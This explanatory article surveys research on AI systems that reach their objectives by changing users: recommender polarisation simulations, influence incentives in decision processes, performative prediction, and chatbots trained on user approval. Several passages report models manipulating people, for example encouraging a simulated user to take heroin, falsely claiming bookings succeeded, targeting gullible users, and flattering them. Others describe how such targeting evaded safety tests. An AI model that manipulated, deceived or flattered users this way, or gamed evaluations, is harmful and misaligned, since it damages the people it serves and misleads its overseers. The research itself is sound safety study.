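# When AI systems meet their objectives by changing the people they serve

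## What does it mean for a system to succeed by changing its users?

Many computer systems choose what people see, what advice they get or what price they pay, and the companies that run these systems measure the results. A video site counts the minutes people watch, a chatbot company counts approving ratings, and a car insurer counts claims. These numbers depend on what people do, so a company can improve them by serving people better or by changing the people. Since the late 2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have worried about the second, mostly in recommender systems, the software that picks the next video, post or product for each visitor. They fear that software designed to search for whatever improves these numbers may change people without anyone having planned it.

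Changing people is not always harmful. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the drivers brake and the predicted collisions don't happen. The alarm has changed what its users do, as they wanted it to.

### Objectives, proxies and kinds of change

A system's *objective* is the quantity that its builders designed or trained it to raise or lower, such as clicks, ratings or claim costs. The *operator* is the company or public body that runs the system and sets the objective. A *user* is anyone whose behaviour affects the objective, such as a viewer, someone chatting to an assistant, or a policyholder. Operators can rarely measure what they want directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. For example, an insurer that wants to know how likely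 each driver is to crash counts hard braking instead.

"Changing the user" can mean changing their behaviour, their beliefs or what they want. Suppose three commuters switch from driving to taking the bus, and all buy the same ticket. The first switches because parking fees have doubled, and would go back to driving as soon as they fell. Only this commuter's behaviour has changed. The second always wanted the quicker trip and switches after finding out that the bus is ten minutes faster, so a belief has changed. The third has taken the bus for a year, has come to like reading on the way, and would now choose it even if driving were just as quick and cheap. This change in what a person wants is called a *preference shift*.

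In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) add mood to the list and cite separate studies in which on-screen content affected people's behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. They also point out that the usual measures of engagement (how much people click or watch) don't account for these changes. A recommender could completely replace a user's tastes and still perform well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

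### Four ways to reach a target

Suppose an insurer covers 100 drivers who make 10 claims a year, and its managers want 8. Of these drivers, 80 are careful, each with a 5 per cent chance of a claim each year, and 20 are risky, each with a 30 per cent chance. On average, the careful group makes 4 claims a year and the risky group makes 6.

The insurer can serve these drivers as they are, with quicker repairs or a fairer price for each. That may please them and make money, but it leaves the count at 10.

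It can attract different people. A discount for drivers who accept a tracking device in the car appeals most to those who expect to do well on it. If eight risky drivers leave and eight careful ones take their places, the expected number of claims is 88 × 0.05 + 12 × 0.30 = 8. Nobody drives differently, and the eight who left still crash at the old rate, but another insurer pays their claims. A difference between a programme's participants and everyone else that existed before the programme began is called a *selection effect*.

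The programme can change how its existing drivers drive. If the 20 risky drivers slow down enough to cut their crash risk from 30 to 20 per cent, the total becomes 80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.20 = 8 crashes a year, two fewer than before. This is a *behaviour effect*, a change in driving that the programme causes.

A system can also succeed by changing the record. If ten crashes happen but two drivers pay for their own dented bumpers because a claim would raise next year's premium, the insurer records only eight. Proxies create even more opportunities for this. A driver who runs an amber light to avoid a hard-braking mark lowers the braking count without driving more safely. Improving a proxy without improving what it stands for is called *gaming*.

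| Route | Claims the insurer counts | Crashes among its current customers | Crashes among the original 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve people as they are | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attract different people | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Change the people it has | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Change the record | 8 | 10 | 10 |

An insurer that watches only its own claims cannot tell whether its customers are driving more safely, its clientele has changed, or drivers are leaving dents unreported. Finding out requires following the original 100 drivers, including the ones who left, and counting crashes instead of claims. Even then, 100 drivers are far too few. At this claim rate, luck alone typically moves the count by about three claims a year, so a fall from 10 to 8 could be due to chance.

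Suppose the operator of a video recommender wants the average viewer to watch 60 minutes a day instead of 50. Here, serving people as they are does raise the average, since a keen cook who gets better cooking videos will watch more of them. But the average also rises if busy people leave and those with more free time stay, if a casual viewer develops a taste for three-hour conspiracy documentaries, or if the site plays the next video automatically and counts the minutes after the viewer has fallen asleep.

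Krueger and colleagues draw a similar distinction. A recommender can score better by predicting clicks more accurately or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. It can change who its users are or what a given user is interested in. As an example of the first kind of change, they describe a media outlet whose inflammatory stories appeal to people with extreme views and alienate moderates, which can register as an improvement in the recommender's performance. *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses "learning" for discovering what consumers want and catering to it, and "steering" for pushing their consumption towards something that suits the platform. *Performative Power* (2022) extends this distinction from predictive accuracy to objectives in general.

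An objective contains an *influence incentive* when changing the user would raise the system's score, even if nobody intends it. Whether a system acts on the incentive depends on how it learns, and most of all on how far into the future its training counts the results of its actions.

### Russell's argument about clicks

Much of the later work goes back to a short passage in *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The passage discusses the algorithms that choose content on social media, which are typically designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. Russell says that changing people's preferences to make them more predictable achieves this better than showing them things they already like to click on, because the platform can then give them items that they will very probably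 click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the algorithm gains by moving users towards the extremes. In Russell's words, it "learns how to modify the state of its environment", which in this case is the user's mind.

The passage is part of Russell's broader criticism of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who do this had better be quite sure the purpose is one they really desire. On Russell's account, nobody checked whether click-through was such a purpose.

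The argument does not assume that the algorithm is malicious or understands people. Russell told the World Economic Forum in an interview that such an algorithm represents each person only as a click history, a list of what it presented and whether the person clicked. Training produces a rule for choosing the next item from that history, and selects for rules that raise the long-term rate of clicking. One nudge has little effect, but hundreds a day can change a person a great deal. Russell called the resulting polarisation a by-product and gave the companies some benefit of the doubt about their intentions, but added that when an algorithm earns a lot of money, there is pressure to leave it alone.

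It is hard to dispute that an incentive exists, provided that some users are easier to satisfy than others and that training rewards clicks over a long enough period. The claim that algorithms are already reshaping politics is much bolder. The book links them to the resurgence of fascism and the possible end of NATO. Russell was more careful in the interview. He said that the companies keep the relevant data to themselves and that the datasets open to outsiders are suggestive but not conclusive. When he said that algorithms have learnt to manipulate people, he added that this was according to mathematical models.

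The effect may be smaller than it seems for other reasons too. Changing someone's politics is slow and uncertain, and a recommender may gain far more clicks by getting better at finding what that person already likes. Some apparent shifts in preference may also be changes in what people know. A viewer who finds a new channel and then watches every episode has learnt that the channel exists, but may want the same things as before.

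### The call for a science of preference change

In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) name Russell's passage as the origin of their work. In the same year, with Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, they proposed a new field called Preference Science to study how AI systems change what people want.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that behaviour feeds back into preferences, since people often come to like what they have been doing. They are responding to designers of nudges, who often say that they merely influence behaviour and leave every option open. Commercial recommenders target behaviour (clicking, buying, staying on the site) and change preferences as a side effect. The paper also includes a rough causal diagram in which a person's preferences depend on behaviour,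 on capability (people tend to like activities they find easy) and on the surroundings in which they choose.

Their definition of preference covers any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking something. This is broad enough to include habits and emotional reactions, so almost any influence on a person will change some preference. But preferences can't simply be read off people's choices either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that, without further assumptions, nobody can work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it. For example, a log of clicks isn't enough to tell whether a late-night viewer loves the videos or can't stop watching them.

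*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers that can conflict: momentary wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and abstract values. Someone who stays up until two watching videos and regrets it in the morning may not have changed at all. The recommender may have satisfied a momentary want they already had, at the expense of a longer-term goal. So a system that serves people as they are may still serve them badly, depending on which layer of their preferences it satisfies.

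Franklin and colleagues add that people have preferences about their own preferences and about how they acquire them. Someone might be glad to have learnt to love opera but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages. Changing a person's preferences can therefore be permissible or manipulative, though philosophers disagree about where manipulation starts. One possible test is *endorsement*, a person's considered approval of a change in themselves, given beforehand, afterwards or both.

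Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asks whether a machine should try to help the person who exists now or the one who will exist in thirteen years, given that the machine may gradually mould the later one to be easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health does that better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

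In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable preference influence occurs in practice. Researchers have since begun to measure preference change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their stated preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. In shorter experiments by the same team, people who had asked for a human listener and got an AI were also more willing to choose an AI next time.

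Part of this may be a change in belief. Someone who expected a chatbot to be useless for comfort and found otherwise may want the same thing as before but know more about where to get it. These results also don't show that any objective rewarded the chatbot for winning people over.

### Why look at car insurance

In *usage-based insurance*, also called telematics insurance, the price depends on how, when, where or how far a customer drives. A device in the car or a phone app records the trips, and the insurer uses the data to calculate a *driving score* that sets a discount or surcharge.

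Such programmes make a useful test case because their aims and effects are relatively easy to observe. The insurer says it wants people to drive more safely and offers them money to do so, while a video site states no aim of making its viewers more predictable. The recordings show behaviour on each trip, and researchers can check the score against crashes, but they have no comparable count of changes in viewers' tastes.

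A driving score only partly resembles Russell's algorithm. It is usually a fixed model, in which people choose what to record and how much a hard stop or a late-night trip should count, then leave the formula in place until they revise it. It is not an agent that tries things out on drivers and discovers its own strategy. Insurance can therefore provide evidence of how people respond when they are paid to improve a score, and of how easily a selection effect is mistaken for an improvement, but not of whether learning software will find tactics that nobody designed. An insurance company does search slowly for what works, because managers keep the discounts that lower costs and drop the others, but those managers know what they are trying.

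## Why can optimisation reward a system for changing people?

Russell's argument concerns software that learns from the results of its own choices. Computer scientists usually describe such software with a *Markov decision process*, which assumes a fixed standard for judging results. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues replaced that standard with those of a person, which can change. Their version can be used to calculate when changing the person increases the system's reward.

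### A decision process with a changeable judge

An ordinary Markov decision process has four parts. The *states* describe the situation, such as what a viewer has watched so far. The *actions* are the system's options, such as the videos it could recommend next. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, so the state must include any relevant history.

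A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search, largely by trial and error, for the policy with the highest total reward. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps counted in that total. At H = 1, only the immediate result counts, while at H = 100, a recommendation that loses a click today can still be the best choice if it brings in two more next week. If watching one video makes a viewer more likely to click on others, a policy that exploits this pattern scores higher, even if nobody programmed the system to change people.

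Carroll and colleagues call their version a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, written (S, Θ, A, T, R). As before, S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The new element, Θ, is a set of *cognitive states*. Each cognitive state, θ, covers everything about the person that affects how they would judge a step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, so a change in θ is not always a change in preferences. The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′, given the current ones and the system's action a. An action can therefore change the person's cognitive state as well as the state s. The reward, R(s, a, s′; θ), now depends on the cognitive state from which the person judges the step.

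Two cognitive states can give the same step different scores, so someone has to decide whose score counts. One option is to let the person judge each step as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward* objective:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃; θ₂) + … (H terms)

Another is to let the person as they were at the start judge everything, which gives the *initial reward* objective:

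R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₀) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃; θ₀) + … (H terms)

The formulas differ only in the subscript on θ. (The paper compares eight objectives in all.)

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Suppose a recommender decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy videos. Bob starts out disliking them. If the system shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it then stops, he goes back to his original views. Carroll and colleagues assign these scores:

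| Who is judging | System shows no conspiracy videos | System shows conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, a system that never shows the videos earns 10 at every step, or 10H over H steps. If a system always shows them, original Bob gives the first step −100 and converted Bob gives each later step 100. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200.

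| Horizon (steps) | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, converting Bob gives the system a higher total reward, because his original objection lowers the total once, while his later approval raises it at every step. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning typically have this objective without anyone having chosen it, because each click reflects what the viewer wanted at the time.

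Defending real-time reward on the grounds that converted Bob really gets 100 a step from his new life assumes that both Bobs score on the same scale. If converted Bob's scores were 5 and −5 instead of 100 and −100, he would rank the options the same way, but converting him would never increase the total reward, because 5 a step is less than the 10 a step available without conversion. Original Bob can't protect himself by reporting a bigger objection, say −10,000, because converted Bob could inflate his own scores in return.

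An example in the paper's appendix is harder to defend, because the original and changed selves would both rather be left alone. The original self gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while the changed self gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Because the changed self scores both options 20 points higher, a system maximising the total would create that self against the wishes of both.

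This arithmetic does not show whether a given influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues apply the same numbers they used for Bob to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she is glad of them and would want them even when tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, even though the mathematics is the same in both cases.

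### Letting the first Bob judge everything

If later approval is the problem, an obvious fix is to ignore it and score every step by Bob's original preferences. Under this initial reward, three steps without conspiracy videos earn 30 and three steps with them earn −300, so the system doesn't show him the videos.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes. Three steps of conspiracy videos now earn 300, and three steps without them earn −300. If Bob drifts back to his original views, the best policy is to convert him again, even if he objects, because his objection doesn't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months what he likes may not help, because if the system has kept him converted, he will still say he likes conspiracy videos.

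Initial reward can even favour changing a person's preferences away from the original ones it uses to score outcomes. In another of the paper's examples, which the paper admits is a little implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system can get him to two only by making him aim for three, which it can do by making him anxious about dehydration. The result scores a perfect 0 by the original Charlie's preferences, up from −1, but −5 by the anxious Charlie's.

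This objective resembles a common method of training AI systems, in which developers use people's feedback to build a model of what people want, then train the system against that model. How close the resemblance is depends on details such as when people give the feedback and whether they are judging their own conversations.

### How far ahead the system counts

Bob's case depends on the horizon, and Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about it. They consider a finite process in which the person has two possible cognitive states, original and changed, and starts in the original one. Every action has a predictable result. The person changes only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a situation it can reach, and the change is permanent. Suppose the best long-run average reward per step is higher, by some fixed margin, after the change than without it. Then,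 beyond some horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person.

The proof compares a limited loss with a steady gain. Reaching the influencing action takes a limited number of steps, so only a limited amount of reward can be lost along the way. After that, the influencing policy gains at least the margin per step on average, so its total reward must eventually be higher. If the influence loses 20 clicks up front and then brings one extra click every ten days, it takes 200 days to make up the loss. A system is therefore rewarded for the influence if its results are counted over a year, but not if they are counted over a week.

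The theorem does not cover Bob, who reverts as soon as the videos stop, though the sums above settle his case directly. It also does not establish how long the horizon has to be for any real product, or that a learning algorithm will find the influencing policy. Its most important condition is that the changed person yields more reward. If people with new tastes click no more than they did before, the theorem gives no reason to expect influence.

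Short horizons can cause problems too, as clickbait shows. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so showing it can be the best choice at H = 1 and a bad one over a month. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may reward slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit of compulsive viewing.

The incentive to influence people can also appear at one horizon and disappear at a longer one. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them earns −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence earns more in total at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and less at all others. An engineer who tested this system only at horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive.

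### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

These examples show which policy is best in theory. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a small simulation of political news to test whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find such a policy. The paper defines *user tampering* as a recommender manipulating a person's opinions through its suggestions to increase long-term engagement.

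The recommender makes 30 suggestions in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five simulated users has a probability of clicking on articles from each type of source. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts at 40 per cent for left-wing articles and 10 per cent each for centrist and right-wing ones. The recommender can influence users in one way, loosely based on research which found that seeing a lot of the other side's content can polarise people further. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

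Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates how much total reward will follow from each action in each situation. They chose a simple form that provably converges on the best policy. The recommender receives only click data, with no information about users' opinions and no model of polarisation.

The policy it learnt for left-wing users had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the users' responses revealed what type of user they were. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which they now liked much more than before. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. Centrist users, who could not be polarised in the simulation, mostly got what they already liked. The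 same phases appeared with users who had not been part of the training.

The gain was small, though. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learnt policy with a crude one that recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The crude policy earned a similar number of clicks, probably because there was little to gain. Thirty left-wing articles at the strong-left user's starting rate would bring in 12 clicks, while the three phases would bring in roughly 15 even if that user reached the 75 per cent ceiling halfway through. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying for that reason, since training kept arriving at the manipulative policy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. But they had deliberately picked an algorithm that pursues even very small gains in clicks. Commercial systems learn from noisier data and may never detect so slight an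 advantage. The simulation also assumes that a handful of articles can polarise someone, so it cannot answer the important question of whether this happens to real readers.

### Incentive, ability and intention

The claim that a recommender "has an incentive to manipulate" its users can mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

An incentive to influence people is a property of an objective and its setting, so it can exist even when the software in use is too simple to act on it. Under Carroll and colleagues' broad definition, an objective creates this incentive if every policy that maximises it changes how the person's cognitive states develop, compared with a system that does nothing. This includes side effects. A recommender rewarded only for being random would count, because its choices would still affect people, even though those effects add nothing to its reward. The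 definition also requires specifying what "doing nothing" means, which is awkward for a news feed that has to show something. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a narrower definition, in which the change in the person must lie on the causal path from the recommendation to the reward. The random recommender has no incentive to influence anyone under this definition.

To tell whether a trained system has learnt to exploit an incentive, we have to examine its behaviour. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when exploiting it would improve performance, *revealed* when a given learning method would learn to exploit it with enough capacity and training, and *pursued* when the system actually does so. A present incentive can remain unrevealed because training ignores later effects. Even a revealed incentive can go unpursued because there is too little data, or because the system can improve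 more easily by making better predictions. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose testing whether an incentive is pursued by training the same recommender in a world where its suggestions don't affect preferences, and checking whether it would ever recommend something different. This is easy in a simulation, but nobody can create that second world for real users, so researchers need experiments or a good model of how people change.

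*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a toy world to give intention a modest, checkable meaning. A person is standing on a short path beside a river, and the agent can either take a long way round for a small reward or push the person into the water and take the short path. An agent that simply maximises reward pushes the person, but if the person is already off the path, it just walks through. It uses the person's position as a means to an end. In this sense the right-wing articles in the news simulation were also a means, since the recommender showed them to get later clicks on something else. Software can have such intentions without understanding what it is doing, and we cannot infer from them what the company intends. Managers may set out to hook people with software that learns nothing, or may be dismayed by what their software has learnt.

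### Do short-sighted systems escape the problem?

Many recommenders predict what a person will click on next and show it, rather than using reinforcement learning over long horizons. They are trained by *supervised learning*, in which a model learns to match its predictions to recorded outcomes. If training does not reward later effects, it seems that the system cannot learn to bring them about.

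Krueger and colleagues tested this with two miniature problems. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, and the best honest prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Cheating this way adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now in exchange for a smaller error later. The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

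| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. An agent that considers only its current reward should therefore defect every time.

With ordinary training, the systems behaved as intended in both tests. Adding an outer layer called population-based training often made them fail when populations were large. This layer runs many copies of a learner side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts the training settings. Each copy still learned only from immediate results, but those that had happened to sacrifice something earlier were now in an easier position, so they scored better and were copied. The objective had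 not changed, but the outer layer made later effects influence which copies were kept. Companies that try several versions of a product and keep the one with the best quarterly figures may be doing something similar by hand.

Even without the outer layer, an agent set to ignore all future reward can learn to cooperate by accident. In a further experiment, a Q-learning agent with this setting cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw the reward for defecting after defecting (−0.5) and for cooperating after cooperating (0). In those data, cooperating looks about as good as defecting or better, although defecting gives a higher immediate reward whatever the previous move was.

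Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with several types of user. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender predicts which type of article they will click on and puts it at the top of the page. Seeing the article makes users of the same type more interested in its topic. It also makes them more or less likely to come back, depending on how much they already liked the topic. Over 20 paired trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary ones. They also changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests both faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, they caused larger shifts than the ordinary recommenders when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and smaller shifts when it was below.

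The users changed under the ordinary recommenders too, because the simulation makes every top story more appealing to whoever sees it. After a few hundred steps, the site was typically serving a single type of user. So the experiment cannot show whether real news sites change their readers, but it does show that changing the training method can make users change more, even when the measure of success stays the same.

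### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

A supervised model can change people without any outer layer, because someone acts on its predictions. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a framework for analysing such cases. A prediction is *performative* if it affects the outcome it predicts. The model then has to be judged on data it has helped to create. If D(θ) is the pattern of outcomes that follows when people use a model with settings θ, the model's *performative risk* is its average error on D(θ).

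A model is *stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the outcomes the first model produces. It is *optimal* if its error on those outcomes is no higher than any other model's error on the outcomes that other model would produce.

Suppose a streaming service forecasts what share of a club's fans will watch tonight's match, and promotes the match harder the higher the forecast. The share who watch is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50. In one line, with numbers that fit the paper's own coin-flip example:

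Stable: forecast 75%, and 75% watch (average squared error 0.188). Optimal: forecast 83%, and 77% watch (average squared error 0.183).

The optimal forecast is off by six points but still has the lower error, because it gets more fans to watch, and a group is easier to predict when nearly everyone in it does the same thing. This is a small example of Russell's argument about predictable people.

Ordinary retraining settles on a forecast of 75 rather than searching for the 83. If the service starts with a forecast of 70, it observes 74 per cent watching, updates the forecast to 74, then observes 74.8, and so on towards 75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a clear lowest point) and people don't react too sharply to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining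 may never settle.

The objection about supervised systems is therefore partly right. Retraining raised the share of fans who watch from 74 to 75 per cent, but only as a by-product, and it didn't raise the share further even though doing so would have brought an extra gain. A forecaster who is paid for accuracy and knows the effect of the forecast has an incentive to take that gain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies payment schemes that reward honesty as long as forecasts don't affect events. When they do, the report with the highest expected payment generally differs from what the forecaster believes. The paper shows how to design a scheme for yes-or-no questions that brings the highest-paying report as close to honesty as one likes, provided the forecast's effect is limited, but this is impossible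 with more than two possible outcomes.

Stability is not much of a safeguard, either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding a stable model converge on the one with the highest performative risk. An accurate system may also be changing people. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape outcomes even when no practical test can distinguish its predictions from what happens. The service that forecasts 75 per cent is exactly right every night, but its records alone would not show that it had created some of the demand.

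The strongest reason to doubt that short-sighted systems are safe is that they can be built to predict long-term results. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked each video by predicting how much the viewer would watch over the whole session. Such a system optimises each choice only one step ahead, but its prediction includes everything that tends to happen afterwards. Once the system is deployed, the company collects data on which choices led to long sessions under the current policy. Retraining on these data updates the predictions, which changes the policy. Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop is a standard method of reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating the loop leads to the same policy that reinforcement learning would find over the full length of the session. Likewise, a system that predicts whether people will still be subscribers in a year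 effectively has a one-year horizon.

Real systems fall short of this ideal. Long-term results are hard to predict, audiences change for other reasons between training rounds, and companies filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had studied how much these factors weaken a recommender's ability to influence people.

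## Do AI systems already change the people who use them?

In a simulation, researchers decide in advance how people will react. Concluding that a real product has learnt to change its users requires three conditions. The company must have trained or tuned the product towards a target that the change in users helps it reach. The users must have changed compared with similar people who used something else. And the difference must not come from self-selection, as it would if a companion chatbot's users were lonelier than other people before they signed up. Experimenters can rule out self-selection by randomly assigning people to different systems.

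There is good evidence on each of these points, but most of it comes from different systems.

### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined how a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, learns to influence people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and trained it further to win approval from simulated users, played by other language models. There were four settings:

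| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learnt to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take heroin again | Encourage it |
| Advice | Is unsure about a risky choice, such as skipping a transplant drug | Play down the risk |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails | Pretend the booking worked, or discourage it |
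| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. They then repeated the process with the updated model. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that real chatbots collect because it needs only a rating for each answer, not a comparison between two answers to the same question.

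The original model behaved well apart from some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. One simulated user was a chef who had promised his wife to stay clean after an overdose. When he asked about taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit, the trained model told him it was a great idea.

The training looked only one or two turns ahead. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. So harmful influence doesn't require a long horizon if the user approves before the damage occurs. For example, someone who believes that a restaurant table is booked can give a thumbs-up immediately and learn only on arrival that there is no booking.

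The incentive to influence users is clearest in the advice setting. Simulated users who take the risk enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model gains by changing what they do. In the therapy and politics settings, users already want to hear "yes", and the model can gain just by saying it.

### How the model found the susceptible users

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2 per cent of users did. The model also received clues to each user's character in a short "memory", like the notes some chatbots keep between conversations. It learnt to give harmful advice to the susceptible users and to behave well with the others.

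In one example, the researchers gave the trained model the same message from two versions of a chef called Mateo, who wrote about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the memory described Mateo as independent, the model suggested looking into the causes of his anger. When the memory described him as gullible, the model told him that his wife needed to be more submissive and his staff more fearful.

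In follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible. The model could also identify them from arbitrary traits, slight differences in their first message, or their reply to its first answer, though it sometimes made more mistakes with these clues.

Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests did not reveal the targeting. On two measures of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and one of toxic language, where higher scores are worse, the original model scored 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12, and the model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10. The tests don't include the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so the model responds much as it would to an ordinary user.

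One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. In the therapy setting, it did improve the test scores, to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, so a harmful model looked safer than the original.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a five-point harm scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, so it learnt to discourage users from booking, which is much harder to recognise as a problem than a false confirmation.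 One user wondered whether the subtitles at a film festival would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass.

All the users were simulated, and they rewarded harmful replies because the researchers had set them up to do so. Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority of users who behave this way would be enough. That is a fair point, because 2 per cent of a large chatbot's users is millions of people. But we cannot learn from the experiment how many real people would reward harmful advice, or whether the advice would change what they do.

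### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

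OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's checks before the launch also relied partly on user approval. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and how they used it. These users seemed to like it, and most automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. User approval had therefore helped to shape the model and then to get it released. This resembles the outer layer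 of training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which kept the copies with the best scores.

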